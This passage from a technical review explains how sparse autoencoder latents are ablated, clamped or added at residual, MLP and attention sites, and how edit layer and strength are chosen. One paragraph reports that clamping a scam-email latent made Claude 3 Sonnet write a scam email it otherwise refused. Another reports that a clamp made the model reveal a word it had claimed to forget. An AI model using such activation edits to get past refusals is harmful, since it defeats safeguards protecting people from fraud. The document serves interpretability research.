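# Choosing the site and layer for interventions on sparse autoencoder latents

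## What is edited, and at which points of the transformer

At every token of a text, a language model computes long vectors of numbers, called its activations. A single coordinate of such a vector rarely has a meaning that a person could state. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that encodes one of these vectors as a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros, then decodes the longer vector into an approximation of the original. The units of the longer vector are the SAE's latents. Many latents are active (nonzero) only on text about one recognisable thing, so researchers take a latent to correspond to a feature, meaning some property that the model itself represents.

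A latent can be active on a topic without the model using it, so researchers test whether the model uses a latent by changing it while the model runs and observing the effect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When they held a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on bugs in computer code. When they held it at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they held it at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

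Researchers can thus use the same operation to test what a latent does or to steer the model. Both uses require choosing where to apply it, and a model with dozens of layers has many possible places.

### A layer as two additions

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps one vector per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to the present one. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that for layer $\ell$

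$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a_\ell$ is the attention output, and $m_\ell$ is the MLP output, which the MLP block computes from $r_{\ell-1} + a_\ell$. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block removes it.

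Researchers usually train dictionaries at three sites in the equation: the residual stream $r_\ell$, the attention output $a_\ell$ and the MLP output $m_\ell$. A dictionary trained on the residual stream decomposes the accumulated sum, while one trained on an attention or MLP output decomposes only that component's contribution before it is added to the stream.

Suppose the layer 5 MLP writes three units of a feature into the residual stream, and the layer 10 MLP writes one more unit in the same direction. A residual-stream latent for the feature at layer 10 will have a value of about 4, and setting it to zero removes both layers' contributions. The corresponding latent in layer 10's MLP-output dictionary will have a value of about 1, and setting it to zero leaves the three units from layer 5 in place.

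Editing the MLP output $m_\ell$ and editing the residual stream $r_\ell$ differ only in what the dictionaries measure. Adding a fixed vector $\delta$ to $m_\ell$ changes the stream after the layer to $r_\ell + \delta$, just as adding $\delta$ directly to $r_\ell$ would. Adding $\delta$ to the attention output $a_\ell$ changes the stream by $\delta$ plus the resulting change in the MLP output, because the same layer's MLP block comes after attention.

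### From an activation to latents and back

Let $h$ be the activation vector at whichever site the dictionary reads. The encoder and decoder are

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The value of latent $i$ is $f_i$. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the latent adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. The expression inside the brackets is the vector of pre-activations, and the activation function $\sigma$ determines which of them stay nonzero. Training moves $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping the number of active latents small. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

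Four activation functions recur in the literature:

- ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations of each vector and sets all others to zero.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times K$ largest across a training batch of $n$ vectors, so that some vectors get more latents than others; after training, one fixed threshold for all latents takes over.
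- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues brought to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

The choice among them matters again after an edit, since a changed activation can carry other latents across the cutoff.

Each latent has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it, and the two can differ. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain why edits use the decoder vector. To detect its target well, the encoder vector has to cancel out anything else in the activation that resembles it, so its weights mix the signal with corrections for noise, while the decoder vector has to produce the signal itself.

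### Ablating, clamping and adding

Write $v$ for the current value of the chosen latent at some token and $d$ for its decoder direction.

Ablating the latent sets its value to zero. This has an effect only at tokens where the latent was active, so it tests whether the model was relying on the latent there. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) multiply $v$ by a factor, where a factor of zero is ablation.

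Clamping sets a latent's value to a chosen number $\alpha$, whether or not the latent was active. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token position and express $\alpha$ as a multiple of the latent's maximum over the SAE's training data. They typically had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, and suspect this is because a latent normally activates along with several related ones, while clamping changes only that latent. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Jørgensen and Hansen, working with Google's Gemma 2 models, tried raw values between 100 and 575 and chose the best one for each latent.

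Adding puts $c\,d$, for some constant $c$, into the activation. The change is the same at every token, while a clamp adds more where the latent was low and less where it was high. Adding needs no encoder unless the researcher changes the latent values instead, as *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) does. Its edit adds to the latent values and passes the result through a ReLU, so a negative addition can lower a latent only to zero, but subtracting $c\,d$ directly from the activation has no such limit.

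Raw edit strengths do not carry over from one site to another. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the length of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Clamping a latent to 200 may therefore be a large edit at one site and a negligible one at another. To compare sites, the strength has to be set relative to a reference such as the latent's own maximum or the typical length of the activation vectors.

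### The error term, and two ways of applying an edit

A dictionary never reconstructs its input perfectly. The difference between the input and its reconstruction is the error term, $e = h - \hat h$, which can be large. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Anyone editing the latents has to decide what to do with this error.

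The usual procedure keeps it. Split the activation into $h = \hat h + e$. Change one latent from $v$ to $v'$ and decode again; since the decoder is linear, the reconstruction becomes $\hat h + (v' - v)\,d$. Then add the old error term back:

$$h' = \hat h + (v'-v)\,d + e = h + (v'-v)\,d .$$

The decoder bias, the other latents and the error term all cancel. When several latents are edited at once, their changes sum. Ablation sets $v' = 0$, clamping sets $v' = \alpha$, and adding sets $v' = v + c$. Templeton and colleagues describe this procedure in words, Jørgensen and Hansen give the equations, and according to *The Anatomy of Alignment* it is also the convention in software libraries such as SAE-Lens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes the same difference for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input, and adds it to the MLP output.

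In this form the SAE only computes the change, and its reconstruction never enters the model. The later layers run as usual on $h'$ and may offset part of the edit.

The alternative is to put the edited reconstruction in place of the activation:

$$h'' = \hat h + (v'-v)\,d = h' - e .$$

When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, the model loses the error term as well, so any change in its output mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Researchers routinely measure the second effect as a check on quality, so its size is known for many dictionaries. For example, the public SAE catalogue Neuronpedia has an entry for a residual-stream dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. It lists a cross-entropy loss (the average penalty for mispredicting the next token) of 2.94 for the intact model and 3.05 with the reconstruction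 in place and no latents edited.

Jin and colleagues provide a starker case, with dictionaries on the residual stream of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Unedited, the model completed 68.0% of its simulated tasks, but it completed only 34.8% when the activation at layer 31 was replaced by its reconstruction. When they instead kept the error term and ablated randomly chosen latents one at a time, success stayed at 68.7%, and when they ablated latents whose activity tracked events in the robot's movement, it fell to 48.8%. Replacement alone lowered success by 33 points, compared with 19 for ablating the most consequential group of latents. At layer 16, replacement reduced success to zero even though the dictionary explained 99.9% of the variance. In a second robot model, π0.5, replacement barely reduced success at any layer they tried, so the effect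 has to be measured for each model and layer.

With the replacement method, an edit's effect can be measured against the unedited reconstruction, so that the error term is missing from both sides of the comparison. This cancels the constant effect of omitting the error term. But because the later layers are nonlinear, the model may still respond to the edit differently than it would with the error term present.

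The replacement method also distorts comparisons between sites. Lieberum and colleagues found that putting reconstructions into Gemma 2 raised the loss consistently more at the residual stream than at MLP or attention outputs, although the dictionaries reconstructed a roughly similar share of the variance at all three. They conjecture that this is because one block's output is only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output changes the stream little, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. Replacement would therefore make a residual-stream edit look more powerful than an MLP edit even if the two latents had equal effects.

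### An edit in two dimensions

Take an activation $h = (3, 2)$ and a dictionary with three latents, no bias, and decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. Suppose the encoder returns the values 1.5, 2 and 0. The reconstruction is $1.5\,d_1 + 2\,d_2 = (2.7, 1.6)$ and the error term is $(0.3, 0.4)$.

| Edit | Error term kept | Activation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 2.0) | (2.7, 1.6) |
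| Ablate latent 2 | (1.8, 0.4) | (1.5, 0.0) |
| Clamp latent 2 to 5 | (4.8, 4.4) | (4.5, 4.0) |
| Add $1 \times d_2$ | (3.6, 2.8) | (3.3, 2.4) |
| Clamp latent 3 to 2 | (3.0, 4.0) | (2.7, 3.6) |
| Clamp latent 2 to 2.5 | (3.3, 2.4) | (3.0, 2.0) |

The second row comes from subtracting $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $(3, 2)$. The two columns differ by the error term in every row, even the first, which has no edit. In the last row, the edit and the missing error term cancel, so the replacement method gives the model its original activation. A researcher would wrongly conclude that raising latent 2 has no effect.

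The example also shows that the better method, ablation with the error kept, can leave part of a feature in place. The latent should have been 2.5 but the encoder returned 2, so the error term is half a unit of $d_2$. Ablation removes only the 2, and the remaining half unit goes on to the later layers. Real dictionaries also miss part of a feature in this way. Templeton and colleagues note that the sparsity penalty they used makes SAEs systematically underestimate active latents. So when an error-preserving ablation shows no effect, the model may still have had access to the feature through the part that the dictionary missed.

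### Where published dictionaries read

Training dictionaries for every layer of a model is expensive, so many researchers use published ones. Gemma Scope, from Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a suite of more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries. It covers all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, describes the suite's successor for the Gemma 3 models, which reads at the same three sites. The effect of an edit depends on exactly where those sites are.

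The residual-stream dictionaries read $r_\ell$, after both blocks of the layer have added their outputs. Gemma 2 normalises at the end of each block as well as at the start, using RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. The MLP dictionaries read after the normalisation at the end of the MLP block. They therefore read the vector $m_\ell$ that is added to the stream, and the normalisation does not rescale an edit made there.

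The attention dictionaries sit further back. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel; the model concatenates their outputs into one vector $z$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, normalises the product and adds it to the stream. The dictionaries read $z$. After an edit the block therefore adds

$$a_\ell' = \text{RMSNorm}\big(W_O z + (v'-v)\,W_O d\big).$$

The decoder direction $d$ of such a latent is not a direction in the residual stream, so it must be multiplied by $W_O$ before it is added to $a_\ell$ or compared with the direction of a residual-stream latent. Elhage and colleagues show that this product is a sum with one term per head, so a single attention latent can act through several heads.

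The closing RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so a very strong clamp at this site cannot make the attention output grow without limit. It turns the output towards the direction of $W_O d$ and shrinks the rest of the heads' output at that token. At the MLP and residual sites, doubling the clamp roughly doubles the vector added to the stream. The same is true of attention edits in models without a closing normalisation, where only the linear map $W_O$ lies between the edit and the stream.

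This is hard to tell from the labels. In Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 24-gemmascope-att-65k*, the dictionary is titled "Attention Out", but the technical field below gives the reading point as hook_z, the concatenated head outputs. In Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one part of the newer suite, the folder for this site is named attn_out.

To ablate or clamp a latent, a researcher has to choose a site, a layer, and how many layers to edit. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, so the same formula applies at 126 points. Published experiments have often settled on one of them for practical reasons. Jørgensen and Hansen picked layer 32 of that model early on, expecting a layer in the second half to steer reasonably well, and added layer 17 arbitrarily as a check. A researcher can also apply an edit at several layers in the same forward pass, but the old value $v$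 at each later layer then comes from an activation that the earlier edits have changed.

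## The view that one edit in the middle of the residual stream is enough

Researchers who steer a model with an SAE latent most often edit the residual stream at one layer near the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues trained their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on activations from halfway through the network. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers as its main site. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding a single latent's decoder direction at one selected layer, at every token but the first, produced higher refusal rates on unsafe prompts than any other steering method compared. Steering with randomly chosen latents disrupted the model's behaviour indiscriminately.

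The case for this practice starts from the additive structure of the transformer. Add a vector $\delta$ to the stream after layer $\ell$, and the stream after the last layer $L$ becomes

$$r'_L = r_\ell + \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a'_k + m'_k),$$

where the primes mark outputs that the blocks compute from the edited stream. Every later block reads a stream that contains $\delta$, and attention carries its influence to later tokens as well. Unless some block removes it, nobody needs to add it again.

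An edit to the MLP output of the same layer would affect the same later layers, so the case for editing the stream depends on what its dictionary captures. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in "cross-layer superposition", with their parts spread over several layers because little in training confines a feature to one. The stream adds those parts together, and one latent can capture the sum. They also chose the stream because it is narrower than the hidden layer inside the MLP block, which means its dictionaries take less compute to train. MLP outputs are as wide as the stream, so this second reason does not favor the stream over them.

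At the point of the edit, the residual stream contains only what earlier layers have contributed. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature which later layers are still building cannot be properly interpreted from the middle. This is a reason to edit deeper in the model, but doing so leaves fewer layers to turn the concept into behaviour. A direction for secrecy does not by itself make any particular word likely, so later layers have to combine it with the prompt to produce a secretive answer. In Gemma 2 9B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 41, an edit after layer 20 passes through 21 more layers, while an edit after layer 36 passes through only five. Near the input, the model may not have formed the concept yet. The middle is a compromise, and Templeton and colleagues chose it because they expected abstract features there.

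### What clamping did in Claude 3 Sonnet

Their results fit that expectation. One latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers. When it was clamped to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Clamping a scam-email latent to ten times its maximum led the model to write a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. With a latent for AI assistants clamped to minus twice its maximum, the model described itself as a person. When asked to forget a word, the model normally claims to have done so. With a latent for inner conflict clamped to twice its maximum, it revealed the word and explained that it cannot forget.

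The multiplication example is the best evidence for the view, because the later half of the model must have used the edited value in further computation. An edit that only promoted words about addition would not have produced the number 3.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether any plausible direction at that layer would have worked. For seven cases in which a latent had steered the model, they built another direction from the same few example texts by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. This direction steered about as well as the latent in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. They tuned its strength by hand and describe the comparison as informal. They tested only one layer, so the experiments show that one edit in the middle can work but don't show whether it works better there than at other layers.

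The strengths they needed are a problem for this view. If one latent carried the whole concept, clamping it at its ordinary maximum should be enough, yet most of these edits went well beyond that. They suggest that related latents normally activate together and the clamp moves only one of them. For example, when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the later layers receive a sum such as $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3$, with separate latents for the bridge, the city and famous landmarks. The edit supplies only $\alpha d_1$. Raising $\alpha$ makes up for the missing terms only to the extent that $d_1$ overlaps with $d_2$ and $d_3$, or that later layers respond to $d_1$ alone. If this explanation is right, editing at one site may still be enough, but the edit would have to change several latents. Other explanations are possible, for instance that the edit has to outweigh a prompt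 about something else.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

How strongly a latent activates on a text is a poor predictor of its effect on the model. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between a latent's activation and the effect of ablating it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored these two properties separately and measured how the scores vary with depth, using residual-stream latents from Gemma Scope.

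Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. To obtain it, they treat the latent's decoder direction as if it were the final state of the model: they apply the final normalisation and the output matrix, and keep the tokens that come out on top. This technique is known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens $T$ that also appear in the list $\mathcal{L}$:

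$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \mathcal{L}\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the activation of the strongest latent at that point. They then take the list's best-ranked token, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{intact}}.$$

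A latent at layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Under strong steering, the model repeats "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent at layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

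Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. A few latents scored high on both, but these tended to produce words that commonly accompany the concept. For example, steering with a "contact" latent yielded "lenses".

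Low output scores in the middle layers don't establish that editing there is ineffective, because the score counts only how much an edit promotes, at the next position, the tokens that the decoder direction would promote if no layers followed. Claude's addition latent, which acts by changing a calculation, might well score near zero. A low score in the middle can therefore mean either that a latent works through later layers or that it does very little. Arad and colleagues also replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, so their scores include the effect of losing the error term, which can differ from layer to layer.

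The output score is a useful filter. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no gain. Restricting the pool to later layers raised the average to about 0.8, and filtering within those layers raised it to the same 1.1 to 1.4. Depth accounts for part of the gain, and the choice of latent within a layer accounts for much of the rest. The test is somewhat biased towards the filter because the same token list defines both the score and success.

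AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), is a more independent test. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. In Gemma 2 9B, the benchmark tests layer 20, near the middle, and layer 31, about three quarters of the way through.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
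|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means (no dictionary) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction, no dictionary) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

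Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their filtered latents with AxBench's published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the output score as one step in choosing latents, also found its contribution rather modest.

The comparison between layers favours the middle more than the scores by depth did. In the run by Arad and colleagues, the later layer did better without a filter, but the middle layer did better with the strict filter. This suggests that good steering latents are rarer in the middle but at least as effective once found. The two methods that obtain a direction without a dictionary also did better at layer 20. The evidence is limited because the two layers have different latents for different concepts, and the filter may leave more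 latents at one layer than at the other.

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison of layers 17 and 32 of the same model does not establish which layer is better for steering. They matched latents to the tags of posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, tuned the procedure at layer 32 and kept layer 17 out of the tuning. For several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. They plot the two layers side by side but do not say which is better, and a lower result at layer 17 could be due to tuning the procedure at layer 32.

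### How the cost of steering changes with depth

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly a latent must be steered to make a model refuse more often. They added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and recorded the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They chose latents that were active more often on such prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's output. The table gives the share of latents that never reached the threshold. For the latents that did reach it, the last column gives the rank correlation between the coefficient needed and "neighbour density", the average cosine similarity of a latent's decoder direction to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

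| Model | Layer | Depth | Never reached threshold | Correlation with neighbour density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 92% | text broke down | not significant |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | −0.19 |
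| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | −0.22 |

In both Gemma models, steering towards refusal became harder close to the output. A strongly negative coefficient on the unresponsive latents at layer 36 did substantially reduce refusals, but steering them towards refusal needed a larger positive coefficient than the tested range allowed. In Llama, every latent reached the threshold at both depths. These results favour the middle over the last layers, but the shallowest layer tested was at 47% depth, so they do not show that the middle works better than an earlier layer. The keyword search used to measure refusal was also coarse, finding only 57.5% of refusals when checked against an independent judge.

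The negative correlations are relevant to Claude's out-of-range clamps. Latents whose decoder directions lie close to many others needed smaller coefficients. Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap. If two directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ units of the first also adds about $\alpha c$ units along the second. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal latents as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents were. This is consistent with the idea that a concept normally appears as a group of directions, and that editing one latent works best when it also moves the rest of the group.

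A more direct test would be to check whether latents that are usually active together with others respond differently when edited alone. Khan and colleagues measured this co-activation and found no reliable relation to the coefficient, but in their strongest condition 59 of the 75 latents were never active on the texts used for the measurement. The geometric result is also limited, because neighbour density did not predict the coefficient among responsive latents for Qwen3 8B at layer 18.

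### A layer-50 dictionary applied at layer 33

So far the edit has been at the layer where the dictionary was trained. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used a different layer in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered models towards irrelevant topics to see whether the models would return to the question mid-response. For Llama-3.3-70B, their dictionary was trained at layer 50 (62.5% depth), but they added its decoder directions at layer 33 (41% depth) because this gave higher-quality results.

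McKenzie and colleagues were looking for clear cases of a model correcting itself, so "higher quality" here does not necessarily mean better for steering. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it. They acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, but say they fixed the layer before running their main ablation experiments.

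The borrowed directions had enough effect at layer 33 to pull answers off topic. The additive structure of the residual stream helps explain why: whatever the edit adds at layer 33 is still in the stream at layer 50 unless the 17 layers between remove it. But those layers also take the edit as input, and they won't necessarily process it as the same concept. The model may represent a topic along one direction at layer 33 and along another at layer 50.

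Only additive edits can be moved to another layer this easily, because ablating and clamping depend on an encoder fitted to the activations of its own layer. Activations at another layer differ in length and typical content, so the encoder may wrongly mark a latent as active or inactive. Setting an edit's strength as a multiple of the latent's maximum has the same problem, because that maximum was recorded at the encoder's own layer. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this by calibrating each latent's strength on the model's answers.

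*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses the same separation as a general procedure. It takes decoder directions from the dictionary's layer, then tests them at several candidate layers and over a range of strengths. For an additive edit, the edit layer is therefore a separate setting to tune, and the dictionary's training layer is a sensible place to start. Measuring the effect of a mismatch would require applying the same directions at both layers, with strength tuned separately at each.

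### How layers get chosen

The choice of layer often depends on which dictionaries exist. McKenzie and colleagues aimed for about 60% depth in every model, but for Gemma 2 27B they could get dictionaries only for layers 10, 22 and 34. They ran their experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, at 48% depth, because self-correction was more frequent there. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports no SAE results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because there was no suitable public dictionary.

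The popularity of middle layers is weak evidence that they are the best place to intervene, because once a few layers have public dictionaries, later studies use those layers and results accumulate there, however well other layers might work. Studies also differ on which layer is standard. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also cites standard practice, but puts its single-layer baselines at about three quarters of the depth of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

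Zeng and colleagues object to any fixed layer. Recalling a fact may depend mostly on middle layers and completing a grammatical phrase on early ones, so the best layer could change from token to token. They score each layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the next token:

$$s_\ell = \langle \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}),\, h_\ell \rangle .$$

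This score estimates how much worse the model's prediction would be if the layer's activation were set to zero. The method normalises the scores across layers, selects the highest-scoring layer for each token, and trains one dictionary on the selected activations. With 64 active latents, inserting this dictionary's reconstructions into the model lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20 compared with the intact model, whereas reconstructions from a TopK dictionary at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10.

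This is a serious challenge to the idea of one best layer, but the loss figures do not directly show how to steer. The score is calculated from the actual next token, so the choice of layer already uses information about the answer. During generation that token does not exist yet, so a researcher would have to supply some other target. The figures also describe unedited reconstructions, and the layer a prediction depends on most may not be the layer where a new concept is easiest to introduce.

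### Comparing edit strength across layers

Even a study that tried every layer could mislead if it used the same coefficient throughout. The reason lies in the RMSNorm at the start of each block. Apart from its learned factors, it rescales a stream vector $r$ with $n$ coordinates to length $\sqrt{n}$, so a small edit $\delta$ at right angles to $r$ changes the result by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert r\rVert}\,\delta .$$

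A given edit has less effect on the next block when the activation vector is longer. Khan and colleagues report typical lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and about 188 at layer 24. Adding a vector of length 15 therefore amounts to 20% of the activation's length at layer 22 but only 8% at layer 24.

Khan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same lengths. They argue that the fixed coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, which would explain why the text broke down there. This would be true if they multiplied each coefficient by the length of the activation before adding it, but their formula does not show that step. Even then, the edits at the two layers would have been equally strong relative to the stream, so the difference in length would not explain the breakdown. It is hard to say how much of their result at layer 24 is due to depth and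 how much to strength.

Matching edits by their length relative to the stream is better than matching raw coefficients, but it does not make two layers equivalent, because later blocks keep adding to the stream. If those blocks neither remove nor reinforce the edit, the 15 units added at layer 22 are still 15 units at layer 24, where they make up only 8% of a longer vector. An edit added at layer 24 at 20% of the stream's length would be much larger at the output. At equal relative strength, late edits therefore have a larger direct effect, while early edits have more blocks through which to act.

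Another option is to match interventions by their effect on behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues tuned each latent's strength until the model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. When they instead gave all latents the same strength, some made the model produce gibberish and others barely affected it, even though the layer was the same. Once the intended effect is equal across layers, researchers can compare the layers by their side effects, such as lost fluency or worse performance on unrelated tasks.

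Jørgensen and Hansen also avoid the problem of a shared coefficient by using a separate strength for each latent. But they compare only two layers, as AxBench does, which is too few to show a peak in the middle. Showing one would take at least one early, one middle and one late layer, with latents for the same concepts and strength tuned at each layer.

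## The view that the edit belongs in the MLP or attention output that writes the feature

An edit to the residual stream changes the activation along a direction, regardless of which blocks wrote it. Researchers often want this when steering a model, but it reveals little about where the model computes a feature. Researchers who trace circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, therefore often edit latents at the output of an MLP or attention block to change only that block's contribution.

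Suppose a direction has a coefficient of 10 in the residual stream after some layer. Of that, 6 came from the previous layer, 1 from this layer's attention block, and 3 from its MLP block. Suppose also that the dictionary at each site has a latent with exactly this decoder direction, and that the latent's value equals the direction's coefficient at that site.

| Where the latent is ablated | Coefficient left after the layer | Blocks in this layer that read the changed stream |
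|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 7 | none |
| Attention output | 9, if the MLP writes what it wrote before | MLP |
| Residual stream before the layer | 4, if both blocks write what they wrote before | attention and MLP |
| Residual stream after the layer | 0 | none |

The figure of 4 will rarely be exact. Both blocks take the stream as input, so removing the carried 6 can change what they write. If the MLP adds its 3 units only when the direction is strong in its input, removing the 6 also removes those 3, and the coefficient falls to 1. If a block writes more of the direction when little of it is present, more than 4 remains. Even a block that doesn't read the direction gets a different input, because the RMSNorm at its start divides by the length of the stream, which has changed.

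Ablating the MLP latent tests whether the model's output depends on the 3 units that this MLP added. If the output doesn't change, the remaining 7 units may have been enough, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the feature. Ablating the residual latent after the layer tests whether anything later depends on the direction, but the result would be the same whether the MLP had written 9 of the 10 units or none.

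The choice between these two sites therefore matters for ablating and clamping, but not for adding a fixed vector.

### Finding the latents that feed a residual latent

Dictionaries trained at different sites do not come with a list of which latents correspond. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched them by their decoder directions. They took a latent from the residual-stream dictionary after layer $\ell$ and compared its direction $d$ with every decoder direction at three earlier points: the residual stream after layer $\ell-1$ ($R$), the attention output of layer $\ell$ ($A$) and its MLP output ($M$). With all directions scaled to unit length, the score for each point is the highest cosine similarity found there:

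$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\}.$$

The latent with the highest similarity is the predecessor at that point. A high $s^{(R)}$ with low scores for both blocks suggests the layer merely passed the feature on. If a block's score is high and $s^{(R)}$ is low, the block probably created the feature. If both are high, the block probably processed something already present. If all three scores are low, the method does not explain the feature's origin. The cutoff between high and low differs from layer to layer.

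The method needs only decoder weights, not text, but the decoder directions must lie in the same space. Laptev and colleagues used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B at the residual stream and the MLP output, with about 16,000 latents each. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries take 2,048-dimensional vectors from before the output matrix, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own dictionaries on the attention output just before the model adds it to the stream.

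In one example, Laptev and colleagues trace a particle-physics latent back through the model. At layer 7, a latent on that path had a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent related to datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its best match in the previous residual stream, a latent about dark matter. At layer 17, the scores were 0.79 for an MLP latent about gauge theories and 0.48 for the residual stream. They think the MLP added new content to an existing topic in both places. If so, ablating the MLP latent would test the effect of that addition, while ablating the residual latent would also remove the older content.

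### How the origin of latents shifts with depth

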